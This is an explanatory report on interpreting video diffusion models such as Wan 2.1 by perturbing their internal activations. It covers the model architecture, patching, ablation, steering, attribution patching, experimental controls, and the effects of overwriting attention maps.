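# Interpreting Video Diffusion Models by Perturbing Their Internal Activations

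## How a video diffusion model works and where its activations can be changed

A video diffusion model is a neural network that generates a short clip by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many steps, usually to fit a written prompt. Along the way, it computes billions of intermediate numbers, called activations. What these numbers encode is learned in training rather than assigned by people, so interpretability research tries to work it out, for instance by testing whether some of them encode the speed of a rolling ball. One way is to change some activations while the model runs, which is called a perturbation, and compare the resulting clip with the one the model generates from the same starting noise without the change.

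Wan 2.1 is a convenient example because many of these experiments use it. Alibaba's Wan Team released it in two sizes, with 1.3 billion and 14 billion parameters, and described it in *Wan* (2025). *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full dimensions of the smaller version.

### From frames to tokens

By default, the small model generates 81 frames of 480 × 832 pixels at 16 frames a second, or about five seconds of video. That is 97 million colour values, far too many for a transformer to process directly, so the model works on a compressed form of the video called the latent. A separate network, the video autoencoder, has an encoder that turns frames into a latent and a decoder that turns a latent back into frames.

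Wan's autoencoder compresses the first frame separately and packs each following group of four frames into one latent frame, which makes 1 + 80/4 = 21 latent frames. Height and width each shrink eightfold, to 60 × 104, and each position holds 16 numbers. The whole latent has about 2.1 million numbers, about 46 times fewer than the video. The encoder is causal, meaning later frames don't affect earlier latent frames, but the transformer passes information both forward and backward in time.

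The transformer divides each latent frame into patches of 2 × 2 positions and converts each patch into a token, a vector of 1,536 numbers. This gives 21 × 30 × 52 = 32,760 tokens. Each token represents a square of 16 × 16 pixels over four frames, or a quarter of a second, which is the smallest region an experimenter can target by editing tokens.

### Removing the noise

The Wan Team trained the transformer by flow matching. Take the latent $x_1$ of a real clip and a block of Gaussian noise $x_0$ of the same shape, choose a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mix them:

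$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

As $t$ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture $x_t$ moves in a straight line from the noise $x_0$ to the clip $x_1$, with constant velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the prompt $c$, and outputs an estimate $u(x_t, t, c)$ of $v$. Training minimises the squared error between $u$ and $v$.

Generation starts from noise alone. A solver moves the latent a short way along the predicted velocity, runs the network again at the new point, and repeats. The simplest solver is Euler's method, which *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) gives as

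$$x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,u(x_t, t, c)$$

with an error that vanishes as the step size $h$ shrinks. Wan takes about 50 such denoising steps. Its default solver, UniPC, is more elaborate and also reuses velocities from earlier steps, but the Euler picture is good enough for reasoning about perturbations.

One big step does not suffice, even though the training lines are straight, because the path followed during generation is generally curved. Squared error is smallest when the network outputs the average of all the velocities compatible with its input. At $t=0$ the input is pure noise with no trace of any clip, so the best output is the average latent of every clip that fits the prompt, minus the noise. As $t$ grows, fewer clips remain compatible, so the average shifts and the path bends. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026), which applies the same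 mathematics to language models, lists this difference between training and generation paths as a general property of the method.

At any time $t$, the mixing formula also gives a forecast of the finished latent, $\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,u$. Early forecasts tend to be blurry, for the reason just given.

Papers differ on which end of the process is $t=0$. The Wan Team and Li and colleagues put noise at 0, whereas *Scaling Zero-Shot Reference-to-Video Generation* (2025) describes the same model, Wan 2.1, with noise at 1. This report uses the Wan Team's convention from here on, in which $t=0$ is noise, $t=1$ is the finished latent, and denoising step 1 is the noisiest. Converting from the other convention means replacing $t$ with $1-t$ and flipping the sign of the velocity, as *Sharpen Your Flow* (2026) does.

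Step numbers need some care too, because the steps are very unequal in length. Wan's default schedule has a "shift" of 5, which crowds the early steps close to pure noise. Write $\sigma = 1-t$ for the weight of the noise in the mixture. The shift turns evenly spaced values of $\sigma$ into

$$\sigma' = \frac{5\sigma}{1+4\sigma}$$

*The Quadratic Geometry of Flow Matching* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for the image model FLUX. Applied to 50 steps, the formula gives the noise a weight of about 0.98 after step 5 and 0.83 after step 25, and the noise and the clip reach equal weight only around step 42. The "first five steps" that recur in this literature are therefore a tenth of the computation but cover only about 2% of the way from $t=0$ to $t=1$.

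*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) reports noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels because noise schedules differ between models. An equal mixture of signal and noise is 0 dB, and a noise weight of 0.99 is −40 dB. Wan's fifth step ends at roughly −33 dB.

### Inside the transformer

Each run of the network passes the tokens through 30 blocks. Every token has a running vector, and each block adds something to it. Researchers call these running vectors the residual stream. Leaving out some normalisation and rescaling, a Wan block makes three additions to the stream $X$:

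$$X' = X + g_1 \odot \mathrm{SelfAttn}(X)$$
$$X'' = X' + \mathrm{CrossAttn}(X', C)$$
$$X_{\text{next}} = X'' + g_2 \odot \mathrm{FeedForward}(X'')$$

Here $C$ is the prompt vectors. The gates $g_1$ and $g_2$ are vectors that depend on $t$ and multiply the addition element by element, so the same block can contribute a lot at one noise level and little at another.

**Self-attention** moves information between video tokens. For each token the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key sets how much the first draws from the second. Stacking the queries, keys and values into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, with $d$ the length of each key,

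$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

The matrix $A$ is the attention map. Each of its rows sums to 1, so the output for a token is a weighted average of values. In Wan, the self-attention map has 32,760 rows and 32,760 columns, or over a billion weights.

A block runs twelve attention heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices and vectors of 128 numbers. Li and colleagues write the heads' contribution to the residual stream as a sum, in which each term is one head's output multiplied by that head's slice of the output matrix. An experimenter can therefore delete one head's term without changing the other eleven in that block.

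**Cross-attention** has the same form, except that the keys and values come from the prompt. A text encoder, umT5, converts the prompt into at most 512 text tokens, and every video token attends to them. In Wan, the prompt's content reaches the video only through cross-attention. The attention map's column for the word "basketball" contains 32,760 weights, which can be arranged back into 21 frames of 30 × 52 to give a heat map of where the model is placing basketball content.

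The **feed-forward network** processes each token separately, expanding its vector from 1,536 numbers to 8,960 and then shrinking it back. An object's position in frame 10 can therefore depend on its position in frame 9 only through self-attention.

Attention as defined so far takes no account of where a token sits. Wan supplies position through rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Write one such pair as complex numbers $q$ and $k$, at positions $m$ and $n$. Its contribution to the dot product is

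$$\mathrm{Re}\left[q\,k^{*}\,e^{i(m-n)\theta}\right]$$

so that only the distance $m-n$ matters. The video version uses separate pairs for frame, row and column, and different pairs rotate at different rates $\theta$. When query and key are identical the contributions are cosines, which all peak at distance zero and fall out of step further away. Other things equal, then, a token draws more from its neighbours in space and time than from distant tokens.

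After the last block, a final layer turns each token into 64 numbers, which form a 2 × 2 patch with 16 channels, like the input patch. The patches, put back in their original positions, form the predicted velocity.

### Guidance

One more operation stands between the network's output and the solver. At each step Wan runs the network twice, once with the prompt ($c^+$) and once with an empty or negative prompt ($c^-$), and exaggerates the difference:

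$$u = u(c^-) + s\,\big[u(c^+) - u(c^-)\big]$$

This is classifier-free guidance, with a default scale $s$ of 5. A 50-step clip thus takes 100 passes through the transformer.

Guidance affects perturbation experiments more than papers tend to make explicit. With $s=5$, the formula becomes $5u(c^+) - 4u(c^-)$. A perturbation that changes a run's output by $\delta$ therefore shifts the final velocity by $5\delta$ if it acts only on the prompted run, by $-4\delta$ if it acts only on the other run, and by $\delta$ if it changes both outputs equally. Two experiments that "ablate the same head" may thus differ fivefold in strength, even before later steps compound the difference. *Wan* also reports that the two runs' outputs grow similar late in sampling, so guidance amplifies the prompt's effect mostly in the early steps.

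### Separate and joint attention

Older video models instead handle space and time in separate layers. *AnimateDiff* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose U-Net network reduces the image's resolution in stages to a bottleneck and then increases it again. It keeps the image layers and inserts new motion modules between them. The image layers process each frame as a separate picture, while the motion modules connect each position only to the same position in the other frames. The model therefore has two kinds of attention map, a spatial one within a frame and a small temporal one across frames, and an experimenter can overwrite each separately.

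Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Attention Mechanism in Video Diffusion Models*, doubt that the temporal maps hold the motion and the spatial maps hold everything else. They cite earlier work in which replacing the image layers with those of another image model damaged the motion as well as the picture quality. If the two were cleanly separated, the replacement should not have affected the motion.

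Yang, Teng and colleagues (2024), in *CogVideoX*, argued against separating spatial and temporal attention. Temporal attention links only matching positions across frames, so if a person's head moves sideways between two frames, the head in the second has no direct connection to the head in the first. Information about it has to travel through patches of background, which makes large movements hard to keep consistent. CogVideoX instead lets every token attend to every other token in the clip, and Wan does the same.

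Wan has no separate temporal attention map to overwrite, which makes experiments less convenient. Instead, it has one very large map that divides into 21 × 21 tiles, one for each pair of latent frames. The tiles on the diagonal connect tokens within a frame, and the rest connect tokens across frames.

Wan takes in the prompt through separate cross-attention, while CogVideoX joins text and video tokens into one sequence, so its video-to-text weights are part of the same attention map as its video-to-video weights. A later version, CogVideoX-1.5, also groups latent frames in pairs, which leaves 11 time positions of about eight frames each, compared with 21 positions in Wan. "Token-frame 5" therefore refers to different moments in CogVideoX-1.5 and Wan.

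These older designs also do not use flow matching. AnimateDiff's network predicts the noise in the latent, and CogVideoX's predicts a weighted combination of noise and clean latent. Sampling is still similar, because DDIM, a common sampler for such models, is itself an Euler discretisation of a differential equation, as *From Euler to Dormand-Prince* (2026) notes. In every case, a perturbation changes the network's output at one step, which changes the latent at the next.

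### The places to intervene

An experimenter can zero an activation, overwrite it, add noise to it, replace it with one from another run or push it in a chosen direction. The main places to do so in the small Wan model are these:

| Place | Size | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Latent between steps | 16 × 21 × 60 × 104 | Puts the rest of the run on another path |
| Prompt vectors | 512 × 1,536 | Alters what cross-attention can draw on, in every block |
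| Queries and keys | 32,760 × 128 per head (text keys: 512 × 128) | Shifts attention weights, also by way of the RoPE angles |
| Self-attention map | 32,760 × 32,760 per head | Redirects information between video tokens |
| Cross-attention map | 32,760 × 512 per head | Redirects prompt content to other places or moments |
| Output of one head | 32,760 × 128 | Changes a single term in the residual stream |
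| Feed-forward output | 32,760 × 1,536 | Changes what a block adds to each token separately |
| Residual stream between blocks | 32,760 × 1,536 | Changes everything the later blocks receive |
| Predicted velocity | 16 × 21 × 60 × 104 | Acts on the latent directly |

Most of these places exist once per block, per denoising step and per guidance run. With 30 blocks, 50 steps and 2 guidance runs, that makes 3,000 copies of each. A change at one of them spreads through the later blocks of the same pass and then into the velocity. It can reach the next step only through the latent and any past velocities the solver stores, as UniPC does, because nothing else carries over between steps. The solver adds no randomness, so the same noise and prompt give the same clip, and any difference between a perturbed clip and its matched baseline comes from the perturbation.

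### Readable is not the same as used

Before changing an activation, researchers often want to know what it encodes. The standard tool is a linear probe. Take many clips for which some property $q$ is known, record an activation vector $h$ for each, and find weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ comes close to $q$. Kneifl and colleagues fit theirs by ridge regression, which minimises

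$$\sum_i \left(q_i - w \cdot h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where the last term keeps the weights small. They rendered 200 videos for each of three scenes in a physics simulator (a rolling ball, colliding balls, a ball in flight), so that they knew every speed and every value of gravity exactly. They encoded each video, mixed in noise to a chosen level, ran the model once and recorded the residual stream. The score is $R^2$ on videos left out of the fitting: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

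A probe can score well even if the transformer did not compute the property. There are far more activations than videos, so a probe might fit almost anything. Kneifl and colleagues ruled this out by refitting every probe on shuffled labels, which gave an average $R^2$ of −0.056. The property might also be in the input already, because a latent frame packs several video frames together and so contains a little motion before the transformer processes it. They therefore trained the same kind of probe on the latents. For gravity, read at a single latent frame, even the clean latent gave an $R^2$ of only 0.07 to 0.12 across three models, while the activations gave 0.41 to 0.81. The transformer evidently gathers the information from other frames.

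Correlated properties are harder to deal with. Momentum and kinetic energy correlate at 0.85 in these scenes, so a probe for one would score well on a model that encoded only the other.

Low scores can also mislead. The score for gravity was 0.13 when the team averaged Wan's activations over all tokens, but 0.92 when they averaged over only the tokens around the ball. The first score alone might suggest that the activations contain little information about gravity.

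Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the property being decoded. The experimenter chose the direction $w$, and later blocks may not respond to it. The property may be a by-product of some other computation. Kneifl and colleagues accept that decoding shows only a correlation, and that showing more requires pushing the activations along the direction and checking whether the generated motion changes. Attention maps have the same limitation. Li and colleagues found cross-attention heads whose maps clearly trace the path of a falling basketball, but when they set those heads' outputs to zero, the ball started from a slightly different place and followed the same path. The maps alone would have suggested that those heads plan the motion.

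### Why the models are open-weight

All of this requires access to the network's memory during a run. A company's web service returns only the finished clip. In March 2025, the Wan Team listed OpenAI's Sora, Kuaishou's Kling, Runway's Gen-3 and Google's Veo 2 among the closed models, and HunyuanVideo, Mochi and CogVideoX among those with public code and weights. Perturbation research has used these open models and Wan itself.

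The computation required narrows the choice of model further. The small Wan model has 360 cross-attention heads, and testing them one at a time on a single prompt and seed means generating 360 clips. The model runs in 8.19 GB of graphics memory, which many consumer cards have. Li and colleagues preferred it to the 14-billion-parameter version partly because they found the larger model no better at physics. For now, only the owners of closed models can test whether those models work the same way inside.

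## How a perturbation experiment is designed

The basic experiment compares a perturbed clip with its matched baseline, which is generated from the same starting noise, prompt and sampler settings. One pair is weak evidence, so experimenters repeat the comparison over many prompts and seeds (the numbers that determine the starting noise).

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a component's effect for language models in a way that carries over almost unchanged:

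$$I(n) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(V(x_0, c;\; n \leftarrow a)\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(V(x_0, c)\big)\Big]$$

Here $V(x_0, c)$ is the clip the model generates from noise $x_0$ and prompt $c$, and $n \leftarrow a$ means that the value of component $n$ is replaced with $a$. $\mathcal{L}$ is a number measured on the clip, such as how far a ball travels to the right. The average is over seeds and prompts.

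Kneifl and colleagues tried to make a ball roll right instead of left, using a prompt that lets it leave by either edge. They took 52 seeds whose unperturbed clips show the ball rolling left, pushed the activations toward "right", and counted the clips in which the ball rolled right instead. Matching the clips by seed ensures that a ball that would have gone right anyway isn't counted as a success. A segmentation network located the ball in sampled frames, and software assigned a clip a direction only if the longest unbroken run of detections covered at least 30% of the clip and at least 70% of the movements between frames agreed with the overall displacement.

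Even 52 clips give only a rough estimate of how often a perturbation works. A perturbation that flips none of them could have a true success rate of up to about 6% (at 95% confidence), and a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that results also hold only for the kind of prompt tested. Li and colleagues built their analysis on one prompt, a falling basketball, with one seed, and then repeated the ablations on another seed and on a wooden block sliding down a slope.

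### Five operations

The experimenter chooses an activation vector $h$ to change, such as one token's residual stream after one block. Nearly every experiment on video models replaces $h$ in one of five ways.

| Operation | New value | What a changed clip can show |
|---|---|---|
| Add noise | $h + \alpha\,\sigma(h)\,\varepsilon$ | The output is sensitive to this component |
| Set to zero | $0$ | The output needed the component |
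| Overwrite with a fixed value | $\mu$ | The output needed whatever differs from $\mu$ |
| Patch from another run | $h^{\text{source}}$ | Necessity or sufficiency, depending on the direction |
| Steer | $h + \alpha d$, or a rotation toward $d$ | A push along $d$ is enough to change the output |

The noise formula comes from *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026). The experimenter chooses the strength $\alpha$, $\sigma(h)$ is the standard deviation of the token's own features, and $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal number drawn independently for each feature.

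For example, a token with the four features (2, −1, 0, 3) has a mean of 1 and squared deviations of 1, 4, 1 and 4, so its standard deviation is √2.5 ≈ 1.58. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each feature receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.79. If the random draw is (0.4, −1.2, 0.9, 0.1), the noise is (0.32, −0.95, 0.71, 0.08) and the token becomes (2.32, −1.95, 0.71, 3.08). A token ten times as large, (20, −10, 0, 30), would receive ten times as much noise. The noise is scaled this way because activations differ in size from block to block, and a fixed amount might overwhelm one block and barely affect another.

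Each token in the small Wan model has 1,536 features, and noise spreads over all of them. Along any single direction, the noise moves the token by about 1/39 of the noise's total length (1/√1,536). Noise therefore slightly damages everything the token encodes and can't be used to isolate one property.

Setting a head's output to zero is simpler than replacing it with an average, but zero is not a neutral value for the network. If a head adds roughly the same vector to every token, later layers have been trained with that vector present, and removing it disrupts them for reasons unrelated to the property being studied. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore consider an average over a dataset slightly more principled. In part of their work, Li and colleagues instead use the head's mean output over all positions in the latent. This keeps what the head adds everywhere but removes the differences between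 positions, which presumably matter for where an object goes.

**Patching** takes the replacement from another run of the same network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists this as resample ablation when the source is a run on an altered prompt. The altered prompt determines what the experiment can find. If the only change is replacing "right" with "left", patching locates components that carry the direction, but not those that carry the ball's colour.

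Video diffusion adds a difficulty that doesn't arise with language models, because two runs that start from the same noise with different prompts diverge at each step. By step 20, an activation copied from one run into the other also includes the effects of accumulated differences in the latent. To isolate the prompt's effect, an experimenter can give the network the same latent twice, once with each prompt, and patch between those two passes.

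**Steering** moves $h$ along a direction $d$ and leaves the rest of it alone, more or less. Kneifl and colleagues rotate instead of adding:

$$h' = \frac{\sin\big((1-\alpha)\theta\big)}{\sin\theta}\,h + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,d$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $d$. When the two vectors have the same length, so does the result. Take the same four-feature token, whose length is 3.74, and a direction of equal length along the third feature. With $\alpha = 0.275$, the strength Kneifl and colleagues used for Wan, rotation gives (1.82, −0.91, 1.57, 2.72), still of length 3.74. Adding $0.275d$ gives (2, −1, 1.03, 3), which is slightly longer. Larger additions keep lengthening the vector, while a rotation can't.

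### Where, when and how strongly

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large components, such as the whole residual stream, and working down to single heads and then the connections between them. Among video studies, Esmati and colleagues corrupt one whole block at a time, while Li and colleagues work with heads. Kneifl and colleagues steer at one block but give each token its own direction. They chose block 21 of 40 in the large Wan model, block 3 of 42 in CogVideoX-1.5 and block 16 of 57 in Open-Sora 2.0, another open video generator, so a depth that works well in one model is a poor guide to where to steer in another.

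The choice of which denoising steps to perturb changes both the size of an effect and how it should be interpreted. Esmati and colleagues add noise at every step, and Li and colleagues zero heads at every step by default. Intervening at every step covers any step where a component matters, but it can't show which steps those are. Kneifl and colleagues steer only during the first quarter of the run, until the signal-to-noise ratio reaches about −20 dB.

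The experiment needs to test several perturbation strengths, because a single value can mislead in either direction. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) found that a language model could still recover the right answer when the noise was slightly weaker than in a well-known experiment. A researcher who used only the weaker noise would have concluded that the corrupted activations hardly mattered.

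Having many settings to choose from creates a statistical problem. Thirty blocks, ten strengths and three ranges of steps make 900 settings, and the best of them will look good on the seeds used to select it even if none has any effect. The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of seeds and report the result on another, or to register the choice in advance, as was done for one null result on attention heads.

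### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose a model makes a ball bounce only when one component detects a floor and another detects a falling ball, with a third component combining the two signals. One prompt produces a bounce, and another, set in empty space, does not. Copying the floor component's activation from the empty-space run into the bouncing run removes the bounce. Copying the falling-ball component's activation instead also removes it, so both components are *necessary* for the bounce.

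In the reverse direction, copying the floor component from the bouncing run into the empty-space run does not restore the bounce, because the falling-ball signal is still missing. Only copying the third component restores it, so that component alone is *sufficient*. If either signal had been enough by itself, removing one would have changed nothing, since the other remained, and restoring either would have restored the bounce. Heimersheim and Nanda use this contrast between an AND gate and an OR gate to argue that neither direction of patching can replace the other. They call removal "noising" and restoration "denoising", though the second term is confusing here because denoising already means something else in diffusion models.

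Passing the sufficiency test doesn't show that the third component produces the bounce by itself. It restores the bounce because it carries the results of everything upstream, including the two components that failed the test. In the extreme case, copying the whole predicted velocity at every step would reproduce the other clip exactly but reveal nothing about how the model made it.

A finding of necessity also shows only that this network failed without the component on these prompts, with everything else unchanged. Adding noise supports a weaker conclusion. If corrupting a block makes a falling ball look wrong, the block might compute gravity, or it might pass along information that every later block needs, such as the ball's position.

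### Attribution patching

Patching components one at a time is slow. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a shortcut that estimates all the effects together. Let $f(a)$ be the chosen measurement as a function of one component's activation, with the rest of the baseline run held as it was. Patching in $a'$ has the true effect $f(a') - f(a)$. If the change is small, $f$ is nearly straight between the two points, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives

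$$f(a') \approx f(a) + (a' - a)\cdot\nabla f(a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{I} = (a' - a)\cdot\nabla f(a)$$

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives $\nabla f(a)$ for every component in a single backward pass. Two forward passes give all the values of $a$ and $a'$. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation needed to cover every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in the language model GPT-2 XL by a factor of about 30,000.

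A language model's output gives an obvious thing to measure, such as the preference for one word over another. A video model's output at one step is a velocity, and the finished clip may lie dozens of steps away. Li and colleagues therefore measure

$$\mathcal{L}_m = \sum_{p\,\in\,\text{object}} u(c^+)_p \cdot \Delta_p$$

where $\Delta_p$ is the difference between the prompted and unprompted velocities at position $p$ in the baseline run, held constant. The sum covers only the region where the object ends up. It therefore tracks how strongly the velocity there still points the way the prompt pulls. They compute scores separately for each of the first five steps. Their replacement value, the head's own mean output, is available from the baseline run, so one forward and one backward pass per step cover every head.

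The score leaves out everything that later steps do with the change, and Li and colleagues treat it as an estimate, which they check by zeroing the heads. They found that some heads with substantial scores affect an object's size or appearance but hardly affect its motion.

The linear approximation can also fail badly within a single pass. When only one key changes, the attention weight on its token is a sigmoid of that token's score:

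$$f(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Suppose the baseline score is 6, which gives a weight of 0.998, and patching lowers the score to 0. The weight actually falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. The shortcut uses the curve's slope at 6, which is only 0.0025, so it predicts a drop of 0.015, over thirty times smaller than the real one. If patching instead raises the score from 0 to 6, the starting slope is 0.25 and the shortcut predicts a rise of 1.5. This is three times the real rise, and it is impossible because the weight can't exceed 1.

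Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in language models, especially among queries and keys. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only from there on. They also found that the estimate can fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the measurement by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect part is 4% too large, the estimated total shrinks to 0.008. Blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the results makes this failure less likely, but requires one backward pass per layer.

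Nanda reports that the shortcut works decently for small activations such as head outputs but poorly for the residual stream, and recommends it for generating hypotheses. Kramár and colleagues use it the same way. They rank the components with it, patch the top ones properly, and then patch random subsets of the rest to bound what the ranking may have missed.

### Unnatural activations

All these experiments assume that the perturbed network behaves like the ordinary one with one thing changed. This assumption may be false, because the perturbation can put the network in a state it never reaches by itself.

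Even a patch made entirely of natural values can push activations outside their natural distribution. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin, the points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc, though each coordinate is within its natural range. The argument extends to nearly every shape except a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured three intervention methods commonly used on language models, and all three pushed activations away from the natural distribution.

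Pushing an activation outside its natural range is sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies by a matrix $W$, and the perturbation adds an unnatural part $v$ to the natural activation $h$ such that $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and the layer's output stays the same. But a perturbation can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use and that happens to produce the expected behaviour. The experiment would then appear to succeed, and a researcher would draw the wrong conclusion from it. Distance from the natural activations doesn't show which case applies, because a large change in a direction the next layer ignores is harmless, while a small change in another direction might not be. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

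The remedies reduce the risk but don't remove it. Heimersheim and Nanda report that patching in activations from a real run tends to disturb a network less than ablation does. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a library for analysing the models that score language-model answers, treats zero ablation as inherently unnatural and recommends interpreting its results alongside a check for divergence. Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps activations close to natural ones, which suits interventions that researchers train but not simply setting a head's output to zero.

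### Compensation and compounding

Ablating a component can understate its importance, because other parts of the network may compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in language models, which do little until an ablation disables the main head and then take over much of its work. In one study the backup recovered about 0.7 of the lost effect, so a head that contributed 10 units would appear to contribute 3. Ablating heads in groups helps if the group includes the backups, and so does patching in the restoring direction. In a diffusion model, later denoising steps may also compensate, because the network runs again on the altered latent and may correct it.

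The steps can also magnify a change. Suppose a perturbation alters the velocity by at most $\delta$ at every step, and a difference in the latent alters the velocity by at most $K$ times its own size. For Euler steps of length $\Delta t$, the gap $e$ between the two latents obeys

$$e_{k+1} \le (1 + K\Delta t)\,e_k + \delta\,\Delta t$$

which over a full run adds up to at most $\delta\,(e^K - 1)/K$, where the $e$ in $e^K$ is the usual constant. If $K$ were 3, the final gap could reach 6.4δ, against δ if the steps didn't feed into each other. This is only a ceiling, and a real model may stay far below it. But it means that a large difference in the finished clip can come from a small local effect, and that two components with equal local effects can end up looking very unequal. Comparing velocities at one step on the same latent, as Li and colleagues' score does, measures the local effect.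 Letting the run finish measures what the viewer sees.

Step errors can also make a probe less accurate. To score a finished clip, Esmati and colleagues run the sampler backwards to recover the clip's activations. With 20 backward steps, the recovered noise still reproduced the video with mild quality loss, but their probe for physical plausibility reached an accuracy of only 0.57, compared with 0.82 with 100 steps.

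### Damage and controls

A perturbation that damages a video model badly enough will stop it from generating bouncing balls, but it will also stop it from generating balls at all. Much of the work in a good design therefore goes into showing that the perturbation removed or changed one property rather than ruining the whole clip.

The choice of measurement can make this harder. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a difference between two answers, such as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", can improve when a patch damages the model indiscriminately, because the damage lowers the score of whichever answer was ahead. Esmati and colleagues score clips by such a difference, implausible minus plausible, and acknowledge that it may inherit biases from the classifier. A probe trained on intact videos might well classify a smeared one as implausible. Kneifl and colleagues' flip count is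 safer in this respect because a clip too broken to classify counts as a failure, so damage lowers their score.

Testing a range of strengths can show whether a perturbation steers the video or only damages it. When Kneifl and colleagues pushed every token along the same averaged direction, weak pushes did not change the ball's path, and stronger ones ruined the clip before they were strong enough to turn the ball around. No strength changed the ball's direction cleanly, so they did not count the method as steering.

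A more demanding control adds noise to a different block until the overall loss of quality is the same, which requires a general measure of how far two clips differ. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for experiments on image generators, uses LPIPS, which compares two pictures through the features of a trained vision network, alongside a score for how well the picture fits the prompt. Suppose noise in block 4 lowers a plausibility score by 0.30 and produces an LPIPS difference of 0.5 from the baseline. If noise in another block, raised until its LPIPS difference is also 0.5, lowers plausibility by 0.28, then only 0.02 of the drop can be attributed to block 4 in particular.

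An ablation is usually compared with ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads, preferably from the same blocks and with outputs of similar size. Size is easy to overlook. In *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026), raising selected tokens toward the peak value of one activation dimension improved Wan's clips, while doing the same with a randomly chosen dimension had almost no effect. The peak is 59 times the mean in the effective dimension and about equal to the mean in the random one. If each dimension was raised to its own peak, the random control hardly changed the activations, so its result is weak evidence about what a change of equal size would do.

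For steering, the equivalent controls are random and opposite directions of equal length. Kneifl and colleagues rotated the activation toward $-d$ with the same $\alpha$. This turns it by $\alpha(180° - \theta)$ instead of $\alpha\theta$, and the two angles are equal only if $h$ and $d$ are perpendicular. The reversed push didn't make any left-rolling ball roll right, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the flips. Many unrelated directions might still flip the ball, though, and only random directions can test for this.

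A further control is to measure the result with a different probe from the one that supplied the steering direction. If the same probe does both, the test is almost guaranteed to show success, because the push follows that probe's own weights. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), which studied networks that encode videos rather than generate them, measured the result with a probe fitted on separate data. Before steering, that probe's readings differed from the target angle by 82.9 degrees on average. Steering with directions from 20 other probes cut the error to 11.9 degrees, but with directions from only one to five probes, it stayed above 50 degrees, so a test with a single direction would have missed most of the effect.

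## Overwriting attention maps

One way to learn what an attention map contributes is to overwrite it and see how the clip changes. Liu and colleagues did this one layer at a time, using two fixed matrices. The identity matrix $I$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each token receives only its own value vector. The uniform matrix $U$ has $1/N$ in every cell, so all $N$ tokens receive the same average of the value vectors.

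The two matrices are extremes in a precise sense. Entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention. For row $i$ of the map it is

$$\mathcal{H}_i = -\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

which is 0 if all the weight falls on one token and $\log N$ if the weight is spread evenly. Energy, the sum of the squared weights, runs the other way:

$$0 = \mathcal{H}(I) \le \mathcal{H}(A) \le \mathcal{H}(U), \qquad \mathcal{E}(U) \le \mathcal{E}(A) \le \mathcal{E}(I) = N$$

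With four tokens, each row of $U$ has entropy $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ and the whole matrix has energy 1, while each row of $I$ has entropy 0 and the whole matrix has energy 4.

The energy bounds can fail for $AV$, which a layer passes on instead of $A$. For example, if two tokens have values 0 and 10, the identity matrix outputs (0, 10), with energy 100, and the uniform matrix outputs (5, 5), with energy 50. But if both tokens attend only to the second, the output is (10, 10), with energy 200. Liu and colleagues assume that such cases are unlikely, and the energies they measured in AnimateDiff stayed between the two bounds in every layer they plotted.

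### Why uniform attention stops the motion

A temporal layer in AnimateDiff mixes the values at one location across frames. Suppose a clip has four frames and each frame's value is a single number, the horizontal position of an object: 0, 1, 2, 3. Under uniform attention,

$$UV = \tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\2\\3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5\\1.5\\1.5\\1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

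and the object stands still at 1.5. Real value vectors are not positions, and the residual stream still differs from frame to frame, so one uniform layer need not freeze a clip completely. But that layer now adds the same vector to every frame, and so it can't contribute any difference between them.

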